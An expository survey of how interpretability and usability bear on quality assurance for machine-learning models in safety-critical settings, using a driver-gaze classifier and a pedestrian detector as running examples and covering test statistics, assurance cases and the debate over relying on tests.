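# Interpretability and usability of machine-learning models in quality assurance for safety-critical, changing settings

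## Basic ideas of quality assurance, interpretability and usability

Quality assurance is the planned work that gives people grounds for confidence that a system meets its requirements. With conventional software, engineers do much of this work by following the program's logic, running it, and tracing each failure to a faulty line. Part of this approach doesn't work for machine-learning models, because their behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a programmer. A large neural network, the usual kind of learned model for images, contains millions of numbers and no rules that an engineer can read. Manufacturers and hospitals still want to use such models in cars, aircraft and clinics, where an error can injure someone, and a person has to approve them.

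Interpretability researchers study how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. They also devise explanations, which are statements, pictures or simpler models meant to show why a model behaved as it did. Usability researchers study whether people can reach their goals with a given tool. Approving a model requires both interpretability and usability, since even a correct explanation adds little if the engineers who receive it cannot work with it.

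### An example: classifying a driver's gaze

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, describe a gaze detection system under development at IEE, which supplies sensing equipment to the car industry. A camera on the instrument panel photographs the driver. In one version, a neural network finds landmarks on the face so that software can crop the picture to the eyes. Two more networks, one for each eye, then classify the gaze into eight directions, such as top left or bottom centre. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) covers applications that include detecting inattentive or distracted drivers.

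A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, which combine the numbers they receive and pass the result on. Each connection between neurons has a weight, which is set during training. Engineers feed in an image with a known correct answer (its label) and measure how far the network's answer is from it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over the whole training set many times. Fahmy and colleagues trained a network to classify gaze direction using ten passes over 61,063 images. The images came from a simulator that draws eyes from a three-dimensional model. Because the simulator provides the angle of each gaze, no one has to label the images by hand. An angle between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees, for instance, is labelled top centre.

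A network can score well on its training images by memorising them, so engineers test it on held-out data, which are images not used in training. The gaze network was correct on 95.95% of 132,630 held-out images and 96.84% of its training images. This small gap is evidence that it learned something general about simulated eyes. Fahmy and colleagues note that testing ultimately requires real photographs too, because simulators do not reproduce the world perfectly.

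*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the machine-learning lifecycle into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. If a model fails verification, engineers collect more data or train it again. During deployment, they integrate the model with conventionally built components, monitor it in operation and update it offline or while the system runs.

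### Quality assurance, verification and validation

Official sources all define quality assurance in terms of confidence. *Quality Assurance (Qa)*, an entry in a lexicon kept by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as all planned and systematic activities that provide adequate confidence that something will fulfil its quality requirements. ISO (2026), the current edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 9000, places quality assurance within quality management, alongside planning, control and improvement. Confidence is something people have, so a test result that nobody can interpret adds little to it.

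In safety-critical engineering, the evidence usually goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something engineers can check. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) works through the part of such a case about test data, with a separate subclaim for each important characteristic of the data. One such characteristic is representativity, which for the gaze detector would mean that the test images cover the drivers, head positions and lighting that occur when the car is in use.

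Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements. Ashmore and colleagues include both tests on held-out data and formal verification, in which engineers use mathematical methods to establish that a model has a required property. Validation has two meanings that are easily confused. To a software engineer, it is an independent assessment of whether the system meets the needs of its intended users, so validating the gaze detector would include asking whether eight gaze classes are enough to detect a distracted driver. Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine-learning developers use "model validation" for the frequent checks they make during training to tune a model, so a supplier who reports a "validated" network may be referring only to those checks.

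### Two meanings of "testing"

The word "testing" also means different things in different fields. According to Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate and improve its predictive accuracy, while software testers check a whole system's behaviour against a range of requirements, including robustness and reliability, and look for the faults that cause its failures.

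*Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer et al., 2021) compares how software testers and data scientists test. A software tester writes test cases, each with an input and an expected result, and records which ones fail. Engineers then find and fix the fault behind each failure. A data scientist also has inputs and expected results, in the labelled images of the test set, but usually reports one aggregate figure without listing the images that the model got wrong. For the gaze network, a data scientist would report 95.95% and leave out the 5,371 misclassified images (4.05%) that a software tester would ask for.

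Requirements change their form as well. Nobody can specify the right answer for every possible photograph, so a requirement on a learned model has to be statistical. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is no lower than 95%. The size of the test set then matters. If the measured accuracy is a on n independent test images, a standard approximation puts the lower limit at that level of confidence at

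a − 3.09 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For the gaze network, this limit is about 95.8%, which meets the requirement. If the same accuracy had been measured on only 1,000 images, the limit would be about 94.0%, and the network would fail. The formula accounts only for chance in the selection of test images, not for differences between the test set and real road conditions. Practitioners also find it hard to choose the threshold, according to *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), a synthesis of studies covering more than 4,700 practitioners.

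Authors differ on whether a learned model can contain a "fault". Jöckel and colleagues hold that a trained model has no equivalent of one, because engineers cannot find and fix the single place that caused a particular wrong answer. Engineers have to build a new model and test it on a fresh test set, since knowledge of the old one could leak into the rebuilding. Zhang, Harman and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), define testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs. They count as a bug any imperfection that makes a machine-learning item depart from its required conditions, whether it is in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework. The two positions can be compatible. If the training set has too few pictures of drivers with their heads turned, Zhang and colleagues can call that a bug in the data, and Jöckel and colleagues can still say that no single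 weight is at fault.

This wider notion of a fault is the useful one for approval because it gives engineers something to look for. They can sort failed inputs into root-cause clusters, groups of inputs thought to fail for the same reason, such as a turned head. Researchers can also create a planted fault, a defect they deliberately put into a model or its data to see whether a method or person finds it.

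### Critical and changing settings

A setting is safety-critical when errors can cause harm that nobody can undo or ignore. Ashmore and colleagues contrast a blurred photo from a smart camera, which the owner deletes, with a comparable error in medical diagnosis or a self-driving car. Nearly the same task can occur in both kinds of setting. A gaze classifier that scrolls a page on a phone may be wrong one time in twenty with little consequence, but the same error rate needs justification in a system that decides when to warn a driver.

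Safety standards therefore require more than good average accuracy. IEE's products have to comply with ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, two standards for road vehicles. According to Fahmy and colleagues, engineers following these standards identify the conditions in which each component could become unsafe, plan countermeasures such as redundant parts, and demonstrate that the unsafe conditions are unlikely to occur. An accuracy target can support this demonstration, but the engineers remain liable for hazardous situations missing from the test set. A plausible example for the gaze detector is a head turned as far as the simulator allows, which leaves one eye barely visible. The simulator generates very few such images, so the network could fail on most of them with little effect on its average accuracy.

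A setting is changing, or evolving, when the conditions of use or the model itself change after approval. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If more drivers start to wear tinted glasses, the inputs to the gaze detector drift. If a new car design moves the camera, the same picture of an eye can correspond to a different gaze direction, which makes the old label wrong. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* reports that many practitioners see a need to test in production for this reason. Updates change the model itself, and a retrained model may give a different answer to the same input, so evidence about the earlier version does not automatically apply to the new one.

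### Interpretability, explainability and explanation

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its introduction acknowledges that the field uses "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently, and the specification adopts explainability as the umbrella term. It defines an AI system as explainable if something about the system allows a particular group of people to understand why it behaves as it does. Under this definition, a system can be explainable to its developers but not to a safety assessor.

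The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding those reasons, with or without an explanation. Although "interpretability" appears in the title, the draft defines only intrinsic interpretability, which a model has when its structure or content holds the criteria for its decisions in an intelligible form. A model without it is an opaque box. ISO/IEC distinguish this from a closed box, a model from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. IEE's gaze networks are opaque boxes to the company's engineers but not closed ones, because the engineers can inspect every weight.

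Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Many call a model interpretable if a person can read it directly and explainable if it needs an explanation afterwards, while others treat the words as synonyms. A broad definition is the most practical for quality assurance. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produces its outputs, whether by reading the model directly or through an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is one computed after training for a model that cannot be read directly.

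The draft distinguishes between a rationale and a justification, and the difference matters a good deal for approval. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision, while a justification is information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the gaze network answers "top left" because of a shadow beside the nose. A picture that highlights the pupil, high in the left corner of the eye, would justify the answer but hide the fact that the network will go wrong when the light changes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and an engineer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation. Agreement on outputs does not establish faithfulness, since a short set of rules may reproduce nearly all of a network's answers but compute them differently.

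Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation describes how the model arrived at one output, such as why it classified a particular photograph as top left. A global explanation describes how the model determines its outputs in general, for example by listing the most important features across all drivers. Investigating a single failure calls for a local explanation. A claim in an assurance case usually covers every input within the stated use, so a few local explanations support it only weakly.

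The main families of explanation are these:

- Readable models have a structure that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree.
- Feature attributions give each input feature or pixel a score for how much it contributed to an output; a heatmap colours the parts of an image, or of an internal layer, by those scores.
- Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a slightly more open eyelid.
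- Causal graphs use arrows to show which factors influence which others, and through them the output.
- Concept-based explanations describe the model's behaviour in terms of ideas that people already have, such as "eye half closed".
- Verbal explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences, which the model itself or a separate program may produce.

### Usability for an engineer judging a model

ISO 9241-11 (ISO, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. ISO confirmed in 2023 that the standard remains current. Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, so inspecting the tool alone cannot establish it. A heatmap viewer may be usable for the developer who trained the gaze network but nearly useless for an assessor who has two days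 and no access to the training data.

The three measures translate readily to an engineer who has to judge a model.

| Measure | Meaning in ISO 9241-11 | For an engineer judging a model |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals | Faults found: how many of the real ones, and how many false alarms |
| Efficiency | Resources used in relation to the results achieved | Time spent for each fault found |
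| Satisfaction | How far the user's responses to using the tool meet the user's needs and expectations | The engineer's own rating of the tool |

Effectiveness is the hardest to measure because someone has to know how many faults there were to find. One way to know this is to plant the faults. Efficiency means little without effectiveness, because finishing a review in ten minutes is no benefit if the engineer approves a defective model. Ratings are the easiest to collect, but an engineer can like an explanation that led to the wrong verdict, so experiments with users need to record what the participants found as well as what they thought of the tool.

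## Why an opaque model takes more effort to judge

*Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) discusses why opaque models are harder to judge than conventional software and attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specification. Software testers often work without looking inside a program. In this black-box testing, they choose inputs, run the program and compare its outputs with those its specification requires. An engineer could also run the gaze detector on chosen inputs, but a learned model has no such specification to compare the outputs with. Testers who also cannot read the model therefore have little to work from.

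### Testing without a specification

Felderer and Ramler point out that machine learning reverses the usual order of work. In conventional development, people know the rules before programmers implement them. In machine learning, developers start with inputs and labelled outputs and use a training algorithm to find rules that connect them. They can set a minimum accuracy, but nobody has written down how the model should get from input to output. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples.

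As a result, testers find it hard to choose representative tests. If a heating controller must switch on below 18 degrees, a tester knows to try 17.9 and 18.1. For the gaze network, testers know the angles at which the correct label changes, but not how far a head must turn, or how dark the car must be, before the network starts to fail. Researchers have tried choosing tests by neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network the tests activate, but Felderer and Ramler still consider choosing representative inputs an open problem. Rare cases add to the difficulty. For *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues interviewed a specialist in financial risk whose data contained only 0.01% fraudulent transactions. At that rate, a random sample of 30,000 transactions would include about three frauds.

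Testers also need a test oracle, which is a source that gives the right output for each input. The simulator is an oracle for the gaze network because it records the angle of every eye it draws. A photograph of a real driver has no such record, so someone has to establish where the driver was looking. Sometimes no right answer exists. An interviewee who builds recommender systems told Wang and colleagues that nobody can establish whether a given ranking of search results is the best one. Testers can partly get round the problem with metamorphic relations, which are rules about how two outputs should relate. For example, brightening a photograph slightly should not change the gaze class, although a model can satisfy this rule and still be wrong about both pictures.

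A statistical requirement tolerates some errors, so a wrong output is not necessarily a defect, even when the right answer is known. An engineer who sees the gaze network misclassify a turned head has to decide whether this is one of the tolerated errors or a sign that the network fails on turned heads in general. To decide, the engineer needs more failures and some idea of what they have in common.

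Opacity most directly affects how engineers find the cause of a failure. They cannot trace a network's wrong answer to a faulty line of code, so they have to guess at a cause, collect images that match the guess, retrain the network and check whether the failures disappear.

Only the last of these difficulties comes from opacity alone. A small decision tree learned from data has no specification either, and its testers also need an oracle and a tolerance for errors. But they can read its thresholds. If the tree treats eyes differently once the eyelid covers 40% of the pupil, they know to test at 39% and 41%, and they can ask an expert whether the threshold makes sense. Reading the model gives them some of the guidance a specification would have given.

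### Effects on established quality measures

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) examines where machine learning undermines established ways of measuring quality. The researchers, all at the car-parts supplier DENSO, took SQuaRE, an international family of standards that defines software quality through formulas, and listed the 366 quantities used in those formulas, such as the number of failures in a given period. They then asked whether engineers could still measure each quantity if a model lacked a requirements specification, a design specification, robustness or transparency. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations.

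| What the model lacks | Quantities affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | 8 | Number of distinct contexts of use that the product must cover |
| Robustness | 7 | Number of failures during an observation period, which misses rare cases |
| Transparency | 3 | Number of diagnostic functions that help to find causes |
| Design specification | 2 | Expected time for a given type of modification |

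The twenty affected quantities make up 1.4% of the 1,464, and transparency accounts for three of them. But this count gives every quantity the same weight, and some of the affected ones are central. SQuaRE measures functional correctness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. Kuwajima and colleagues argue that engineers can't determine either number for a system that brakes for pedestrians. Pedestrians vary so much, with age, bags and umbrellas, that nobody can say how many functions "detect a pedestrian" contains. A tiny change to the picture can also turn a correct detection into an incorrect one. The analysis rests on the three engineers' judgement, without measurements from a project, but they agree with Felderer and Ramler that the missing specification causes more trouble than opacity does by itself.

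Engineers often install two components so that one can take over when the other fails, but this helps little if both have the same weakness. Kuwajima and colleagues note that nobody can generally tell what a trained model's weaknesses are. The gaze detector has a separate network for each eye, but both could fail on the same photograph if the training images for both include few turned heads.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

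Since engineers cannot follow a network's logic, they have to rely heavily on tests. Mathematical proof offers limited help because, according to the National Academies, existing methods can certify only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks. The number of tests needed therefore matters, and engineers can work it out with a short calculation.

Suppose that an assessor wants 95% confidence that a component fails in fewer than a proportion p of uses. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a measure of this kind for classifiers, the probability of misclassification per random input. "Random" here means drawn according to the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of passing one test would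 be 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a component as bad as p would probably have failed by then:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the engineers need exactly 29,956 tests, or about 30,000, without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 47,400 tests in total to support the same claim, and if two fail, about 63,000. A component that meets the target can also fail a test by bad luck. One with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure.

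The tests have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 pictures in less than 17 minutes, but they show one driver in one car under much the same light. For the gaze detector, a sensible test might be a whole episode of distraction, and the engineers would then need 30,000 episodes from different drivers and journeys.

The tests also have to match real use, and an overall result is weak evidence about uncommon conditions. In an example test specification for a driving system, Kuwajima and colleagues take 40% of the data from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Of 30,000 such tests, 3,000 would take place on rainy nights. If all of them succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate on rainy nights is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 for each of the four conditions would take 120,000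 tests. Ten characteristics with two values each would give 1,024 combinations, and showing the same rate for every combination would take about 31 million tests. An assessor might not demand that many, but it is hard to decide which combinations can safely go untested without knowing which characteristics affect the model.

By this arithmetic, a conventional program would need just as many tests as an opaque model if tests were the only evidence for it. In practice, engineers also review the program's code and reason about parts of it, so the tests have to support only part of the claim.

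The difference grows when the software changes. After a small change to a conventional program, engineers can work out which parts it affects and concentrate their tests there. Kuwajima and colleagues apply the principle "Change Anything Change Everything" to machine learning, because retraining a model can alter all of its behaviour even if the developers changed only a small part of the data. Engineers who retrain a model every month and need 30,000 tests each time would need 360,000 a year, unless they can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. Rerunning tests on stored, labelled images takes little more than computing time, but engineers can reuse those images only if nobody has used the failures on them to guide the retraining. Trials on roads or in clinics take roughly the same effort every time.

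### What knowledge of the mechanism could save

Knowing how a model works could reduce this effort in several ways. If engineers had good evidence that the gaze network ignores two of the ten characteristics, they could cut the 1,024 combinations to 256. If they knew what each eye network relies on, they could judge whether the two are likely to fail together. If they knew the cause of a failure, they would know which images to collect before the next round of training, and grouping failures by likely cause could leave them fewer images to inspect. Kuwajima and colleagues also suggest that if a network's answer is marked wrong but the network attends to the part of the picture that a person would look at, the label may be at fault rather than the model.

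A simplified calculation shows how such knowledge could replace some tests. Suppose that a component either never fails or fails once in 10,000 uses, and that engineers consider the two equally likely. After about 29,400 tests without a failure, the probability that it is the faulty kind drops to 5%. If evidence about the mechanism had already made the engineers 90% sure that the component never fails, about 7,500 tests would be enough. But if the 90% is unjustified, for example because it rests on a misleading explanation, they will stop testing too soon.

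Understanding a model is only one way to supplement tests of it. Dong and colleagues combine the operational profile with evidence of robustness, meaning how reliably a classifier stays correct when an input changes slightly. Their method works on any trained classifier, even one that nobody understands.

Engineers who understand how a model works still need an oracle to determine where a driver was really looking, and an operational profile to know how many drivers wear tinted glasses. Even if they could read the whole gaze network as a set of rules, they would still have to find out how often those rules give the wrong answer on the road.

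### How practitioners rate interpretability

If opacity makes assurance more expensive, people who build these systems might be expected to care about interpretability. The study by Wang and colleagues suggests that some do and many do not. They interviewed 15 practitioners in Singapore, China, Canada and the United States and asked them to grade the importance of eleven quality properties from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). For interpretability they report 14 grades: two 5s, four 4s, two 3s, four 2s and two 1s. The average is exactly 3. Correctness, by contrast, received ten 5s and four 4s. (The medians in the study run from 0, although the scale starts at 1, so the individual grades are the safer guide.)

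The grades vary with the type of product. An interviewee who detects vulnerabilities in code gave interpretability a 5 because the model has to explain why a piece of code is vulnerable. Another, in financial risk control, gave it a 5 because the government requires a statement of which transactions count as fraudulent. Interviewees who work on business intelligence and article summarisation gave it a 1. These reasons mostly concern what customers and regulators expect, so they provide little evidence about whether opacity makes the developers' own testing harder.

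The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues recruited it partly through personal contacts. The interviewees work in fields such as fraud detection, online shopping and text summarisation, which are quite different from driving, aviation and hospital care. A follow-up survey with 50 responses asked about 21 recommended practices but not about the importance of interpretability, so it provides no further evidence for the grades. The study is good evidence that demand for interpretability varies widely between industries, but it does not measure how many hours an opaque model adds to an approval.

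### The case for relying on tests

Some philosophers argue that engineers and doctors do not need to understand a model if they have tested it properly. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this position reliabilism and credits Alex John London with first setting it out for medical machine learning in 2019.

London starts from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without agreeing on why it works. Evidence that the drugs helped patients was enough. But trusting plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. An engineer who cuts back on tests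 because a heatmap looks sensible risks a similar mistake.

London also points out that experienced clinicians often cannot say exactly what led them to a diagnosis, so a rule against opaque reasoning would exclude a good deal of ordinary medicine. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate one would have avoided. London therefore wants regulators to approve models for specific tasks based on empirical tests, including trials that compare patient outcomes with those under standard care. Hospitals would keep checking a model's accuracy after adopting it. Grote notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already classes such models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines, and that many medical professionals want the same standards of evidence for the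 models as for those machines.

A related proposal by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma bases trust on verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions sensible but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma require a reliable model to be right more often than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could qualify as reliable.

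Krishnan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they can achieve that purpose another way, they do not need to interpret the model. An account of a network's inner workings might not help. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes a comparison with someone who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons fired. Krishnan does not recommend dropping the concept altogether.

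The argument applies well to quality assurance. Suppose that engineers suspect the gaze network of relying on a shadow beside the nose. They can remove the shadow from simulated images and see whether the answers change, without examining the network's internals. The National Academies recommend such tests, which alter the background or other irrelevant parts of an input, as one way to detect shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the right answer in the data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Their report also calls for learned components to show engineers which parts of an image led to an answer. Engineers can test for the shadow only if somebody has thought of it, and seeing what the network uses might give them the idea.

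### Conditions that nobody tested

Critics of reliabilism reply that a test supports conclusions only about conditions like those in the test. Grote argues that this limits models more than drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a well-designed trial will carry over to similar patients elsewhere, although philosophers of science dispute how far it does. A model can be less accurate at another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists on its development data but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

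Shortcuts make the problem harder to notice. Grote also describes a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. If the held-out images come from the same hospitals as the training images, they contain the same clues, so testing the model on more of them raises confidence in it without exposing the fault. An explanation could expose the fault before the model is used at a hospital that marks its X-rays differently.

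This is a good reason to look inside a model, but it does not show that looking is enough. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new conditions. More varied training data might solve the problem without transparency, and an engineer who understands a model perfectly may still not foresee a change in the patients or the lighting.

London also allows for part of the objection by calling for tests on data from varied settings and for limiting each model to the tasks for which it has passed them. How well this works depends on whether users can keep to those limits. A hospital can restrict a model to one camera and one decision, and a clinician can review each result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against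 black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

A car maker has less control over where its product goes. The National Academies describe roads as an open world, in which a system will encounter objects missing from its data. They recommend giving each learned component a detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar. Engineers can test this detector only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones cars will encounter.

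## Deciding what an explanation must show, and for whom

An explanation can save tests or expose a shortcut only if it answers a question that somebody has, and a crash investigator and an assessor have different questions. Engineers should therefore settle five points before they choose a method:

1. the decision, such as whether to release a pedestrian detector for city traffic;
2. the person who takes it, including what that person knows about machine learning and how much time they have;
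3. the stage of the system's life at which the decision falls;
4. the claim on which the decision depends;
5. the kind of evidence that would support this claim.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two neural networks that advise clinicians treating patients on ventilators. One was correct in 86.5% of cases and the other in 87.1%, so on accuracy alone a regulator has almost no reason to prefer either. Feature attributions showed a larger difference. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age and relied more on factors that a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn that a network can ignore such characteristics and still be biased. A regulator therefore can't decide which network to approve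 from the attributions alone, but can use them to ask the manufacturer specific questions.

### The people who need explanations

In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward distinguishes developers from end users. Developers mostly need global explanations because they have to predict where a model will go wrong and improve it, while end users need local explanations of individual outputs. McDermid and colleagues identify eight groups outside the development team, from patients to insurers, and add that a person may need an explanation before the model produces an output, at the same time or afterwards.

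The table applies these distinctions to a pedestrian detector, the part of a driving system that finds people in camera images.

| Person | Decision | Stage | What the explanation has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change before the next round of training | Development | Patterns in the errors across many images, and the reasons for unusual ones |
| Safety engineer | Which hazards need countermeasures | Hazard analysis, before and during development | How a condition such as low sun leads to a missed pedestrian and then to a collision |
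| Assessor | Whether to approve the detector | Before release | Whether it relies on sensible features throughout its stated use |
| Operator | Whether to accept an output or take over | During use, often within seconds | The reason for this output, in a form that takes no study |
| Accident investigator | What caused a crash and how to prevent another | After the event | Why the detector missed this person, and whether the same cause affects other cases |

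An investigator starts from a known failure, whereas an assessor has to look for failures that nobody has seen yet and so cannot just choose the right photograph and ask for an explanation of it. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward similarly distinguishes between understanding a harmful decision after it has happened and predicting harmful decisions to prevent them.

Operators differ greatly in how much time they have to consider an explanation. A clinician can compare it with the patient's other results before acting. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a journey would help drivers. They suggest that a car maker might reasonably choose a more powerful model that gives drivers no explanations, as long as investigators can analyse its decisions after an incident.

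Some questions need an answer from a person. Developers may accept that the detector sometimes mistakes a life-size picture on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, because a stricter setting would miss more real pedestrians. An explanation method can help show the consequences of this choice. According to McDermid and colleagues, it cannot supply reasons that justify the choice to the people affected, so the developers have to give those reasons themselves.

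### How engineers build an assurance case

The claim in the fourth step usually belongs to an assurance case. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) explains how engineers build one using Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming arguments that researchers at York developed in the 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. A diagram contains goals (the claims), strategies (how the argument divides a claim) and solutions (the evidence), and engineers attach contexts, assumptions and justifications to these.

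They work from the top down in six steps. They state the claim, define its terms and the conditions in which it should hold, and choose a strategy for supporting it. They then state the basis for that strategy, carry it out by writing narrower claims, and attach evidence to any claim that needs no further division. They repeat these steps for the remaining claims.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme of claims, arguments and evidence, in which the argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out when the evidence is a picture. For a heatmap that highlights a pedestrian's outline to support the claim that a detector is safe, somebody has to argue that a detector which relies on outlines will miss fewer people under the stated conditions. An assessor can then challenge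 that argument.

Lee and colleagues also explain why the traditional approach fits AI systems poorly. Developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training it. When evaluators have no test oracle, they can often only compare the system with an existing one. A supplier may also change a model without the system owner's agreement, so an assurance case should name the exact version it covers.

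*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) shows where explanations can enter a safety case. It studies a model that supports decisions about taking patients off mechanical ventilation. Nobody can write a complete specification for the model because clinicians disagree about the best treatment, but they can examine an explanation of the whole model and judge whether the model relies on valid clinical factors. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety on their own.

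### Ward and Habli's pattern for interpretability

Engineers often reuse the structure of an earlier argument as a template, called an argument pattern. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide one for claims about interpretability. As Burr and Leslie report, its main claim has this form:

The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}.

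Engineers replace each term in braces with something specific. For the model, they give the version under review. For "interpretable", they state the type of interpretability, such as a model that people can read directly or a post-hoc explanation of single outputs. For the context, they give a time, a setting and an audience. A reviewer can then check whether the method and the form of the explanation suit that context, which isn't possible if the engineers claim only that a detector "is interpretable" without giving an audience or time.

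"Sufficiently" needs a threshold, which the pattern cannot provide. Ward and Habli advise project teams to ask first why they need interpretability and to set requirements accordingly. Ward's guidance lists five things that may need explaining: the learning algorithm, the model's overall logic, the whole system's logic, individual decisions, and how the model's parameters relate to concepts people understand. In a car, the whole system's logic can matter more than the detector's, because radar may still detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

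Researchers disagree about whether the reason for requiring interpretability must always be safety. AMLAS, guidance from York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, counts interpretability as a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to safety outcomes. Burr and Leslie object that this approach, which they also find in Ward and Habli's pattern, separates interpretability from other purposes such as informed consent. A patient may deserve an explanation even if it doesn't make the treatment safer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise places safety alongside privacy and equity. The narrow approach is practical for a pedestrian detector because engineers must name the hazard that an explanation would help them control, but the wider purposes are harder to set aside in a hospital.

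### A short argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a detector has passed its tests in one city, and the manufacturer wants to sell it in another, where crossings have no white stripes. The assessor suspects that the detector relies on the stripes to find people. An argument based on the pattern could run as follows, with illustrative figures.

- Main claim: Version 4.2 of the detector is sufficiently interpretable for an independent assessor to judge, before release in the second city, whether it relies on crossing stripes.
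- Context: The detector processes camera images from urban roads, by day and night, at speeds up to 50 km/h. The assessor understands machine learning, did not build the detector and has two weeks.
- Meaning of "sufficiently": Assessors recognise at least nine in ten detectors that rely on stripes and wrongly suspect at most one in ten that do not.
- Strategy: Argue separately about the content of the explanation, its faithfulness, its coverage and its use by assessors.
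- Subclaim 1: The explanation shows how detections change when the stripes disappear. Evidence: pairs of images that differ only in the stripes, with a count of missed pedestrians for each set.
- Subclaim 2: The explanation matches what the detector computes. Evidence: results on detectors that engineers trained to rely on stripes on purpose.
- Subclaim 3: The explained images represent the stated use. Evidence: a comparison with the operational profile of the second city.
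- Subclaim 4: Assessors reach the right verdict. Evidence: a trial in which they do not know which detectors contain the planted fault.
- Assumption: A detector that engineers train to rely on stripes behaves like one that learned to do so by accident.

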